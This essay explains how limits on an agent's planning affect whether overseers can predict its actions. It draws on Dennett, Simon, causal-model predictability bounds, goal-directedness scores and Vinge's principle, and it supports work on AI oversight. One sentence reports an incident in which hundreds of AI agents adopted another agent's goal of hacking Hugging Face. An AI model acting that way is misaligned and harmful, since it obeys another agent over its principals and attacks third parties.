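# How limits on planning affect whether overseers can foresee what an agent will do

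## Planning limits and what an overseer can forecast

An agent plans when it works out where different courses of action would lead before choosing one. Chess programs do this, as do warehouse robots choosing routes and software agents deciding which files to open. Except in very small problems, no planner can follow every course to its end, so it looks a limited number of steps ahead and considers a limited number of options along the way. Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and psychology have studied these limits for decades, mostly to learn how much they reduce performance. They agree much less about whether the limits make a planner's actions easier or harder for other people to predict.

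Overseers, who are responsible for an agent and must anticipate what it will do, have the most at stake. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain why an overseer cannot just watch and step in. Their example is a software secretary that sorts, answers and declines a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. If the leader approves each item, she loses the benefit of delegating, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she learns of a harm after it has built up. They conclude that she must do much of her work beforehand, by setting rules and the conditions under which the agent hands a matter back to her. They do not ask her to predict every message, but to write such rules she must forecast, at least roughly, what the agent would do under them.

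Inspecting an agent in advance helps less than it does with ordinary software. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that a conventional program's response to each situation exists before anyone runs it, so engineers can test it. An agent that runs on a large language model works out what to do while running, using its goal, its memory and whatever its tools return. Before deployment, overseers can examine only the machinery that will generate the behaviour, so they need to consider how the agent plans when they try to foresee what it will do.

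### Planning as search

The usual picture of planning is a tree. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a position on a board, and an action turns one state into another. The present state is the root, each available action is a branch leading to a new state, and every new state branches in the same way. The tree grows quickly. With three actions available in every state, it holds 120 future states after four steps and more than 88,000 after ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* cites a comparison by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in which a full search of chess would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

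Because the search stops early, the planner needs a value estimate for each state where it stops, which is a numerical guess at how well things will go from there. It passes these guesses back towards the root. When the planner acts alone, a state is worth as much as the best course open from it. Against an opponent, the planner takes the highest value at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, a rule called minimax. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies minimax to a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. The paper's value estimate adds up features such as closeness to the centre and unblocked rows of two or three. Two players could search identical trees and still move differently because one gives more weight to the centre.

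MuZero, a DeepMind program, learns its own model of a game and uses it to plan. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it searches. Each simulation starts at the root of a search tree and follows promising branches until it reaches an untried action. It then adds the resulting state to the tree, estimates that state's value, and updates every state along the path. After a set number of simulations, MuZero picks a move at random, with higher probability for moves the search visited more often.

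*Seer* (2026) describes a design for small research agents that also runs a set number of simulations and caps their depth, but the agent then takes the most-visited action. An overseer with the complete record of a finished search would therefore know that agent's next move exactly, but would know only the odds of MuZero's. Before the search runs, the research agent's move is uncertain too, because the agent randomly samples the candidate actions it will examine. The agent also replans, building a new search tree after every real action, so a plan an overseer reads now may be gone one step later.

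### Depth, budget and reward horizon

People often call an agent "short-sighted" without saying which of several limits they mean. One such limit is planning depth, the number of steps the agent looks ahead before it acts. For example, a delivery robot with a planning depth of three might be at the mouth of an alley with a locked gate five steps down. Its search doesn't reach the gate, so it will treat the alley as open unless its value estimate happens to reflect the gate.

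Search budget is the amount of computation an agent spends on choosing an action, measured for example by the number of states it examines. Suppose three actions are available at each state and the budget is twelve states. The agent can examine every state up to two steps ahead (three states, then nine), or it can follow three single lines for four steps each. The second search goes twice as deep on the same budget, so an overseer who knows only the budget cannot tell how far ahead the agent looks. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2021) examines this trade-off in simulated decision trees. Over a wide range of settings, the best use of a fixed budget was to sample just two branches and search them deeply.

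Hamrick and colleagues set search depth and the number of simulations separately in MuZero. Their standard budgets ran from 10 simulations in a small version of Pac-Man to 150 in 9x9 Go. When they restricted depth during training, two-step planning did surprisingly well even in Go. An overseer should therefore be careful about calling such an agent "shallow". MuZero's training fits its value estimate to rewards that arrive later in the game, so an agent that searches only two steps ahead can act on consequences well beyond the second. A low planning depth limits what the agent computes when it chooses, but the agent may have learned about later consequences beforehand.

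The reward horizon is how far into the future consequences count for the agent, whether or not it can compute them. Designers commonly set it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*. For example, two agents that search the same tree and find the same rewards might have to choose between 1 point now and 2 points in ten steps. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at about 0.70 and takes the 1 point now, while an agent with γ = 0.99 values it at about 1.81 and waits.

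This limit is easy to confuse with planning depth, because the same symbol can stand for both. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the two in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their evaluation horizon is part of the problem and defines what counts as doing well, while their planning horizon is a setting of the algorithm, which a designer may shorten. They note that tree-search programs usually convert the discount factor γ into a number of steps with the formula 1/(1 − γ), which gives 10 steps for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

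An overseer who sees an agent pass up a large distant reward cannot tell from that alone whether the agent failed to find it or gave it too little weight. The difference matters for the next forecast because a bigger search budget could change the behaviour of an agent that failed to find the reward, but not of one that discounted it. The budget may also differ from one task to the next, since Foster observes that present-day agents decide how much computation, money and human attention to spend on deciding.

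### Why the way of deciding matters

Bounded rationality is Simon's term for choosing sensibly with limited time, information and computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed it to replace the perfectly informed, perfectly calculating chooser of economic theory. One form is satisficing, or taking the first option found that meets a set threshold.

Simon's distinction between two senses of "rational" is the part of his work that bears most directly on forecasting. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the actor's goals under the given conditions. On that definition, the goal and the environment determine the behaviour, so a forecaster needs to know nothing else about the actor. If you offer someone a quarter or a dime, you can easily predict the choice, but you will learn almost nothing about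 how the person thinks.

Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so the method of deliberation matters. Simon's example is a salesman who wants the shortest tour through many cities. A best tour exists, but as the number of cities grows, checking every tour soon becomes impractical, so what a real planner does depends on the shortcut it uses. Simon concluded that when the solution to a problem is not obvious to the decision-maker, we cannot expect to predict the choice without knowing what information the decision-maker has, how it represents the problem and which algorithms it has available. He was arguing that economists would have to learn some psychology. The same requirement applies to an overseer, and although it is hard to meet, it does specify what she would have to find out.

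### What to forecast, and from what

An action forecast predicts an agent's next action, a plan forecast predicts the whole sequence, and an outcome forecast predicts the final result. Their accuracy can differ greatly over a long run. If an overseer predicts each action correctly nine times in ten, and her errors are independent, she will predict a full ten-step plan correctly only about 35 per cent of the time. Her outcome forecast may still be accurate if different plans lead to the same result, just as a taxi passenger may be sure she will reach the airport without knowing which streets the taxi will take.

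Researchers who design robots to work near people have tried to define exactly how predictable a plan is. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the predictability of a plan already under way is inversely proportional to the number of ways the observer thinks it could continue. An opening that leaves two continuations is four times as predictable as one that leaves eight. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines predictability in terms of probability and distinguishes it from legibility, which is how easily an observer can tell the agent's goal from its behaviour so far. A taxi's goal may be perfectly legible while its route stays unpredictable. Both works calculate predictability from the human's mental model of the agent, so a planning limit can improve a forecast only if that model includes it.

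The overseer's model of the agent may come from knowing its goal and working out what would serve it, which is enough for the quarter and the dime. It may also come from a record of the agent's past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out how much such a record can predict once conditions change. Several internal models of the world can fit everything the agent has done so far and still favour different decisions in the new situation. The agent is weakly predictable there if at least one decision is bad under every model that fits the record, so that the overseer can rule it out. It is strongly predictable if all those models agree on a single best decision. Both definitions depend on the agent's competence, since an agent that searches poorly might take a decision the overseer had ruled out.

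Finally, the overseer may look at the agent's internals. In a system like MuZero, an engineer can read some of these directly as settings. They are much harder to inspect in a learned planner, a trained network that evaluates future actions internally without a programmed search procedure. Written reasoning falls between the two in difficulty. Chen and colleagues collected 9,696 passages of reasoning that language models wrote while playing four-in-a-row, and turned the moves considered in each into a search tree. They warn against treating such text as a transparent record of how the model decides.

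### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. A second kind of score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An old experiment that Simon recounts shows why one needs both. People had to guess the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70 per cent one symbol and 30 per cent another. The best policy is to guess the more common symbol every time, which is right in 70 per cent of cases. Hardly anyone does this. People look for patterns and end up guessing the more common symbol only about 70 per cent of the time, so they are right in about 58 per cent of cases.

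Now suppose two observers forecast the guesses themselves. One assumes perfect play and is certain that the next guess will be the more common symbol. The other knows the human habit and gives that guess a probability of 70 per cent. Both have a hit rate of 70 per cent, but the first observer gave zero probability to something that happens three times in ten. The usual probability score averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual event, so the first observer's score is infinite. The second observer scores about 0.61, where lower is better and a forecaster who always answers fifty-fifty scores 0.69. An overseer who worries about rare and harmful actions has good reason to care about the probability score.

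Chen and colleagues used both scores to compare rules for forecasting a language model's move from the search tree in its text. One rule passed values back from the deepest positions in the tree, and another used only the position directly after each candidate move. The shallow rule had the better hit rate and probability score for every model they tested. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the shallow rule was right 1,236 times and the deep rule 512 times.

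### A corridor with two rewards

A very small case is enough to show what is in dispute. An agent stands in a corridor of six squares:

| Square | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is there | reward 3 | nothing | the agent | nothing | nothing | reward 10 |

At each step the agent moves one square left or right. Moves carry no penalty, and the run ends as soon as the agent reaches either reward. The action forecast is whether it first steps left or right. The plan forecast is the full list of squares it will visit, including any turning back, and the outcome forecast is whether it finishes with 3 or with 10. The overseer can see the whole corridor and knows that the agent prefers more reward to less, but does not know the agent's planning depth, search budget, reward horizon, or the value it assigns to a square where its search stops.

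People disagree about whether an agent is harder or easier to forecast when it cannot search every path to its end. Those who think rationality makes an agent foreseeable expect this limit to make forecasting harder, because an overseer who knows the agent's goal can work out what a perfect chooser would do, but not how an imperfect one will go wrong. Others think foresight depends on who can compute more, so a limit helps when it reduces the agent's search to one the overseer could do herself. Advocates of short planning horizons expect fewer surprises from an agent that looks only a few steps ahead, since it cannot plan long and elaborate schemes. A more empirical proposal is to measure the agent's limits and include them in the forecast. Some would instead design the agent to accept good-enough plans that people can follow.

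## The view that rationality makes an agent foreseeable

An overseer who assumes the agent in the corridor is fully rational needs to know very little else about it. The reward of 10 is three steps to the right and the reward of 3 is two steps to the left, so with a discount factor γ the agent compares 10γ³ with 3γ² and should go right whenever γ is above 0.3. Almost any γ a designer would choose is higher than that. She can then forecast the first step, the whole route and the final reward without knowing how the agent searches. But suppose the agent looks only two steps ahead. It finds the 3 but not the 10, and goes left unless its value estimates happen to favour the right-hand side. All three of her forecasts fail because of a limit she did not know about. People who hold this view think the corridor is typical, and that every limit is one more thing the overseer has to find out.

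### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the view its best-known form in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways a human opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, the opponent applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, which would work in principle but requires far too much calculation. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions and assumes that no part breaks down. Dennett thought the best chess programs of his day were already too complex for this, even for the people who wrote them. That leaves the intentional stance, from which the opponent attributes beliefs and goals to the machine and predicts that it will do whatever is most rational given them. Against a chess computer, this means looking for the best move on the board and expecting the computer to play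 it.

The method doesn't require the computer to have a mind. Dennett calls something an intentional system if someone can explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A forecaster who prefers to talk about stored information and goal specifications will make the same forecast. Dennett makes the same point with a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing anything about its brain or training.

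The intentional stance works only if the agent tends to act rationally. For animals, Dennett relies on natural selection, which he expects to produce creatures that respond appropriately to the more common events in their surroundings. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives reasons that apply to AI systems. Reinforcement learning, the main way of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds an objective into the training. Competition may also weed out inconsistent agents. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but poorer. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern links consistency to goals by showing that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the average value of some numerical utility. Levine notes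 that even an agent's operator asks what it was trying to do when it books the wrong flight, and concludes that the intentional stance is increasingly useful for describing and predicting AI agents.

So far this shows only that rational agents are foreseeable. Dennett gives a further argument that limits make agents harder to foresee. If you know that an agent has certain beliefs but don't assume that it also believes what follows from them, you can't rule out that it will do something utterly stupid in spite of them, so knowing its beliefs gives you no forecast at all. An agent's beliefs and goal often leave only one or two sensible actions, but there are many ways to go wrong, and an overseer who learns only that the agent is limited has to take all of those ways seriously again.

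Dennett allows for imperfect rationality. He says people start by assuming that a chess computer plays well, and lower their estimate wherever they find a flaw. When a prediction about a person fails, they usually suppose first that the person didn't know something or wanted something else, and only later question the person's rationality. If someone is too unpredictable for this approach, an observer with enough evidence about how that person responds can switch to a kind of design stance. All these adjustments require evidence about the particular agent, which the overseer of a new system may not have.

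### What past behaviour can rule out

The intentional stance seems most valuable when conditions change and no record covers the new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how much an overseer could foresee in such a situation if the agent were perfectly rational. The paper represents the agent's beliefs as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from some of the others and unobserved influences. An outside intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. The agent takes whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to its own model, with utility measured from 0 to 1. The overseer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the results, but not its model.

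An assumption called grounding connects what the overseer sees to what the agent believes. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision open to it, its model gives the true probabilities of what would follow. This assumption is strong but plausible for an agent that has learned by trial and error in that environment. As long as conditions stay the same, a grounded agent is foreseeable in principle, because the overseer can estimate the same probabilities from the record and find the best decision herself. Once conditions change, the models that fit the record may give different predictions.

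The paper measures this disagreement with a preference gap, the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the agent's model. An overseer can rule out decision *b* if some decision *a* has a positive gap over it under every model that fits the record. Weak predictability means that she can rule out at least one decision, and strong predictability that she can rule out all but one.

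The paper's first theorem covers changes in which something outside the agent fixes a variable at a value *z*. In some of the recorded cases the variable already had that value, so the overseer knows how those cases turned out. She has not seen how the other cases would turn out with the variable forced to *z*, and the agent might believe anything about them. To rule out *b* with certainty, she must assume that all these cases would go as badly as possible under *a* and as well as possible under *b*.

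In symbols, let P(*z*; *a*) be the share of cases in which the variable had the value *z* when the agent took decision *a*. Let *c* stand for whatever the agent observes before deciding, let P(*c*, *z*; *a*) be the share of cases with both *c* and *z*, and let E(Y | *c*, *z*; *a*) be the average utility in those cases. The lowest value that the agent could expect from *a*, and the highest that it could expect from *b*, are:

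Low(*a*) = E(Y | *c*, *z*; *a*) × P(*c*, *z*; *a*) / (P(*c*, *z*; *a*) + 1 − P(*z*; *a*))

High(*b*) = (E(Y | *c*, *z*; *b*) × P(*c*, *z*; *b*) + 1 − P(*z*; *b*)) / (P(*c*, *z*; *b*) + 1 − P(*z*; *b*))

The overseer can rule out *b* if and only if Low(*a*) − High(*b*) > 0 for some alternative *a*. The term 1 − P(*z*) is the share of unseen cases. It also appears in the denominators because some of those cases might show the agent the same observation *c*. The "only if" half matters most for an overseer because, whenever the inequality fails, there are two models that fit the record perfectly but favour different decisions, so no analysis of the same record would settle the question.

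### A medical assistant that could go either way

The paper's example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease. Blood pressure also matters, and the example records it as 1 or 0. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and an outcome of 1 means that the treatment worked:

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Outcome under treatment 0 | Outcome under treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
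| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can observe a whole row, because each patient gets only one treatment. But an overseer with enough records can estimate how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment. Treatment 1 works for three fifths of patients and treatment 0 for two fifths, so a grounded assistant gives treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use the assistant for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

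The assistant observes nothing about the patient before choosing, so the denominators in the theorem equal 1. Under treatment 1, two fifths of all patients had blood pressure 1 and did well, so Low(1) is 0.4. Under treatment 0, one fifth had blood pressure 1 and did well. Another three fifths had blood pressure 0 and count as unseen, so High(0) is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both figures are negative, so the overseer cannot rule out either treatment.

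Two models in the paper reproduce every frequency in the records. In the first, once the drug has fixed blood pressure, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. An assistant with the first model would keep giving treatment 1, while an assistant with the second would switch. Both would be perfectly rational, and they would have behaved identically until the drug arrived. The records narrow the possibilities a little, because without them the gap between the treatments could have been as low as −1.

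The result would be more encouraging if the new conditions were closer to the old ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients had already had blood pressure 1, and that 70 per cent of all patients both had it and did well under treatment 1, compared with 20 per cent under treatment 0. Then Low(1) is 0.7 and High(0) is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least 0.4. The overseer can be sure that the assistant will give treatment 1, even though she still doesn't know which model it has.

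Other results in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* fit this pattern. The bounds get tighter if the overseer has watched the agent in several environments. If she and the agent know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, she cannot rule out any decision, however long her record of the agent's behaviour. Small departures from the assumptions also weaken the bounds. If the assistant's beliefs differ slightly from the true frequencies, the bounds widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the assistant instead pursues its own idea of health, one that agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90 per cent of the cases where that outcome is good, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82.

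### An agent that misses small differences

All of this assumes that the agent notices even the slightest advantage of one option over another. The paper relaxes that assumption by adding a margin λ, so that the agent reliably prefers *a* to *b* only if *a* is better by more than λ. The condition for ruling out *b* becomes Low(*a*) − High(*b*) > λ, and the rest of the theorem stays the same. In the variant where most patients already had blood pressure 1, the gap was at least 0.4, so an overseer could still rule out treatment 0 if the assistant's margin were 0.3, but not if it were 0.5. A larger λ can shorten the list of decisions she can rule out but never lengthen it. This is the clearest formal support for the idea that limits make an agent harder to foresee.

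How much this supports the view depends on how well λ represents a real limit on planning. The margin determines when the agent chooses reliably, but not what it does otherwise. An overseer who learns only that a limit may make the agent err in either direction will necessarily be less certain about what it will do.

A planning depth is a different kind of limit, as the corridor shows. On a scale where the larger reward is worth 1, the smaller one is worth 0.3, so going right is better by 0.7. An agent with a planning depth of two and uninformative value estimates still goes left every time. To allow for this agent using the margin λ, the overseer would have to set λ to at least 0.7, and then she could rule out neither direction. If she knew the agent's planning depth and value estimates, she could confidently forecast "left". The corollary therefore shows how much harder a limit makes the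 agent to foresee only when the overseer knows how large the agent's mistakes might be but not how the agent makes them.

The causal models also rule out feedback, in which a variable affects itself through other variables, and the paper warns that its bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters. An agent that replans after every step is constantly responding to the effects of its earlier actions, so an overseer should be careful about applying the bounds to such an agent.

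### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An overseer might want to check how well the intentional stance works for her particular agent before relying on it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The paper defines an agent as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its decisions by supposing that it pursues a given goal.

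The calculation starts from a proposed goal and considers every level of success that an agent could have at it, from the worst possible to the best. For each level, it takes the policy that achieves exactly that much success and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the forecast assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. (For a single choice, these policies are Boltzmann models, with one parameter β for how reliably the agent picks better actions.) It then finds the policy in this set that best predicts what the agent actually does, and compares it with blind guessing:

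MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(D | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

π is the agent's actual policy, and the maximum is over the policies π′ in the set. The sum is over the agent's decisions D. At each decision, s is what the agent knows and k is the number of options it has. E is the average over the situations the agent meets when it follows π.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best forecast gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. A forecast that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 averages −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0.

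MacDermott and colleagues also tested the score in a small simulated world, where an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff while gusts of wind sometimes push it towards the edge. As they raised the share of moves the agent made at random from 10 to 90 per cent, the score fell towards zero. This result fits the view, provided that limits on planning act like random noise.

Their second experiment fits this view less well. They kept the agent's policy optimal but made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell because more ways of behaving now did well at it. An agent can be perfectly rational and still be hard to predict action by action if several actions serve its goal about equally well. Dennett had already listed positions with no single best move among his reasons for calling such predictions "very precarious".

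A policy that always does worst by a goal also scores as high as one that always does best, because β can be negative, and the goal then perfectly predicts that the agent will choose the worst option. The corridor agent that always goes left scores 0.69 if its first step is counted as a single choice between 3 and 10, the same as an agent that always goes right. Yet an overseer who assumed that the left-going agent was rational would have been wrong every time. MEG sets β after the agent's behaviour is known, whereas she has to forecast it beforehand. Inconsistency lowers the score here, so a planning limit that leads to the same mistake every time might not lower it at all.

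An overseer using MEG also has to choose which variables the goal could be about, and a poor choice makes the score meaningless. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets a perfect score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model against its own text would teach her very little. The score also applies only to the conditions in which she observed the agent. She may not have to wait long to detect a distant goal, though. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a later result only through some intermediate state, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the result, so an agent working towards something next week must also be working towards something tomorrow.

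### The overseer has to find the rational act

Even a perfectly rational agent with a known goal is foreseeable only to someone who can work out what rationality requires. Dennett admits that his method fails if the forecaster is not as good as the computer at finding the best move. This problem arises in chess even though both players know the rules and the aim and can see the whole board. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon, who described the difficulty as "uncertainty introduced into a perfectly certain environment by inability" to compute. He was writing about the player's uncertainty, but his description applies equally to anyone trying to predict the player.

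The example of the quarter and the dime made forecasting look easier than it usually is, because the rational choice was obvious and assuming rationality was enough to predict it. In a hard position, an overseer who makes the same assumption can predict that the agent will play the best move, but not which move that is. AI researchers call this difficulty Vingean uncertainty. Levine sees a related "serious drawback" in the theory itself, which is that utility maximisation assumes unlimited computation, something neither real agents nor their overseers have.

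### The overseer has to know what the agent believes

The two versions of the medical assistant had the same goal and past behaviour, and differed only in what they believed about patients nobody had yet treated. More generally, Levine points out that an overseer who knows neither an agent's goal nor its beliefs cannot work out both from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs of goals and beliefs lead to the same behaviour. If an agent in the corridor goes left, it might want the reward of 10 and not know that it lies to the right, or it might know where everything is and prefer the 3.

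Overseers can be wrong about an AI agent's goal, though they often assume they know it because they or their colleagues supplied it. In the July 2026 attack on the website Hugging Face, according to Levine, hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal, hacking the site, that came from another AI agent and not from any human. An overseer who had reasoned carefully from the goal in the human instructions would have forecast the wrong behavior.

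An overseer who knows an agent's goal can learn much more about its beliefs by experimenting than by watching. Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. The experimenter varies the probability of the condition and notes where the agent switches. If the agent switches at a probability of 0.4, it must consider the two treatments equally good at that point. If the first treatment works only when the condition is present and the second only when it is absent, the agent must believe that the first is 1.5 times as effective as the second, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. Each further experiment of this kind yields another equation. A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine summarises, shows that enough of these experiments almost always reveal the relevant part of the agent's causal model. The theorem requires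 the agent to respond well to every intervention, and the result becomes less exact as the agent makes more mistakes.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the approach to agents that pursue goals in several stages. Their method asks the agent to choose between pairs of incompatible goals and infers from each choice which goal the agent could more probably achieve. For example, one could ask a robot to make a sticky door open either more than six times in ten attempts or at most six times, then change the number until the robot's choice flips. From such choices the method estimates P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and the error is at most

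√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where *n* is the largest number of subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence and δ is a cap on how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent that never falls short, the error is at most 0.22 if *n* is 11 and 0.10 if *n* is 51. If the agent may fall short by half, the second figure rises to 0.14.

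The formula gives this view some indirect support, because the overseer learns most from agents that are reliable and can complete long tasks. But *n* counts the subgoals an agent can achieve, not how far ahead it plans, and an agent with well-trained habits might achieve many subgoals while looking ahead very little. The guarantee may also be too conservative. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities even though every agent they trained failed completely at some goals.

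In its basic form, the method recovers the facts about the environment that a competent agent must have picked up. An overseer may already know those facts, and for forecasting she would rather know where the agent is misinformed. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model if we assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs. The agent can still be a mediocre planner, since δ can account for some of its mistakes. However, the method requires an agent that the overseer can question about many goals, in a world where the agent can observe everything relevant.

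Overseers could also train a second system to infer beliefs from ordinary behaviour. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does this with 2,040 recorded episodes from 15 simulated agents, and bases its forecasts on explicit representations of each agent's beliefs and desires. The study tests the system separately on new agents and on two sets of beliefs that never appear in training. The second test is closer to what an overseer faces when an agent is wrong in a way she has not seen before.

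Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only pursues goals that its very next action must achieve, its choices put no constraint on the probabilities that experiments of this sort try to recover. This is because such an agent can choose perfectly well without any beliefs about those probabilities. An overseer who wants to forecast its next action may not need to know them either, so the result does not show that limits on planning make agents opaque.

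## The view that foresight depends on who can compute more

Dennett admitted that assuming an agent is rational doesn't help a forecaster who can't find the best move herself. Some researchers treat this exception as the general rule. In their view, what an overseer can foresee depends on how much she can work out compared with the agent, so a limit on planning helps her if it makes the agent's search small enough for her to do herself. She can check every path in the corridor in a few seconds, but she can't check every option in the problems most agents work on.

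### Vinge's principle

The idea goes back to the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. He planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried to write a similar story, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The discussion forum LessWrong quotes Vinge's account in its article on predicting agents smarter than ourselves.

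Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea into a claim about AI. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves.

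Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers still had good reason to believe it would try to win and would be good at it, because they understood how it searched the game tree. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of knowing less about an agent's actions and more about their result. As a chess program gets stronger, an observer gets worse at predicting its moves but better at predicting who will win.

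A thought experiment in the LessWrong article distinguishes predicting an agent's moves from predicting the outcome. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. She makes the same forecast for both programs at every turn, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that it found something she missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, she concludes that it probably blundered. Her move-by-move probabilities leave out something she knows about Deep Blue, because she cannot work out where all those moves would lead.

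### Simple and rich domains

Vinge's principle doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because a person can learn to play it perfectly and no amount of computing power will produce better play. Juul's *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe* describes a small program that examines every possible game before making its first move, then chooses at random among the moves it finds equally good. An overseer who knows the game as well as the program does can list those moves, but she can't predict which one it will choose.

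Yudkowsky and others call a domain "rich" when surprises like Deep Blue's are possible. Alignment Forum's *rich domain* gives two conditions, both relative to our own intelligence. There must be too many irregular possibilities for us to find all the best strategies, and the known rules must not let us easily prove that some event or achievement is impossible. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* instead defines richness by whether more computing power keeps producing better solutions. By that test, guessing a long password is not a rich problem, even though nobody can search all the possibilities. Every wrong guess is equally useless, so a faster agent might do no better than a person.

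These definitions classify chess differently. More computation keeps improving a program's play, so chess counts as rich by the test of computing power. But Yudkowsky says in *Logical game* that chess is not rich if only the board and the rules exist, although a chess game in the real world is. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives examples of what a real player could do, such as bribing or drugging the opponent, or moving the pieces while they look away. An overseer who doesn't know which move is coming can still list the legal ones and be sure it will be one of them, but she can't list everything a player might do off the board. She may therefore gain more from restricting what an agent can affect than from restricting how far it searches. People may be unable to predict a top chess program's moves, but, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out, the program generally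 won't do anything except play chess.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn the principle into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
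2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof rules out predicting every decision correctly, but an overseer might still get all but one right. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and elsewhere he states the conclusion as a limit on predicting "all decisions". Suppose an overseer predicts a chess program's moves correctly 99 times in 100, and her errors are independent. If she played 40-move games by making the moves she predicted, she would match every one of the program's moves in about 67 per cent of them. In the rest, she would make at least one different move, which might lose the game, so she could be a clearly weaker player than the program even though she predicts its moves very well.

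The step from predicting a decision to making it also ignores how long the prediction takes. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry points out that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. She would eventually get every move right, but far too slowly to play a game. If being smart means reaching good decisions in a reasonable time, her success doesn't make her as smart as Deep Blue. The argument then shows only that she can't predict all its moves quickly. An overseer doesn't always have to be quick, because if the agent will act next week, or if she can make it wait, she may have far more time to predict a decision than the agent has for making it.

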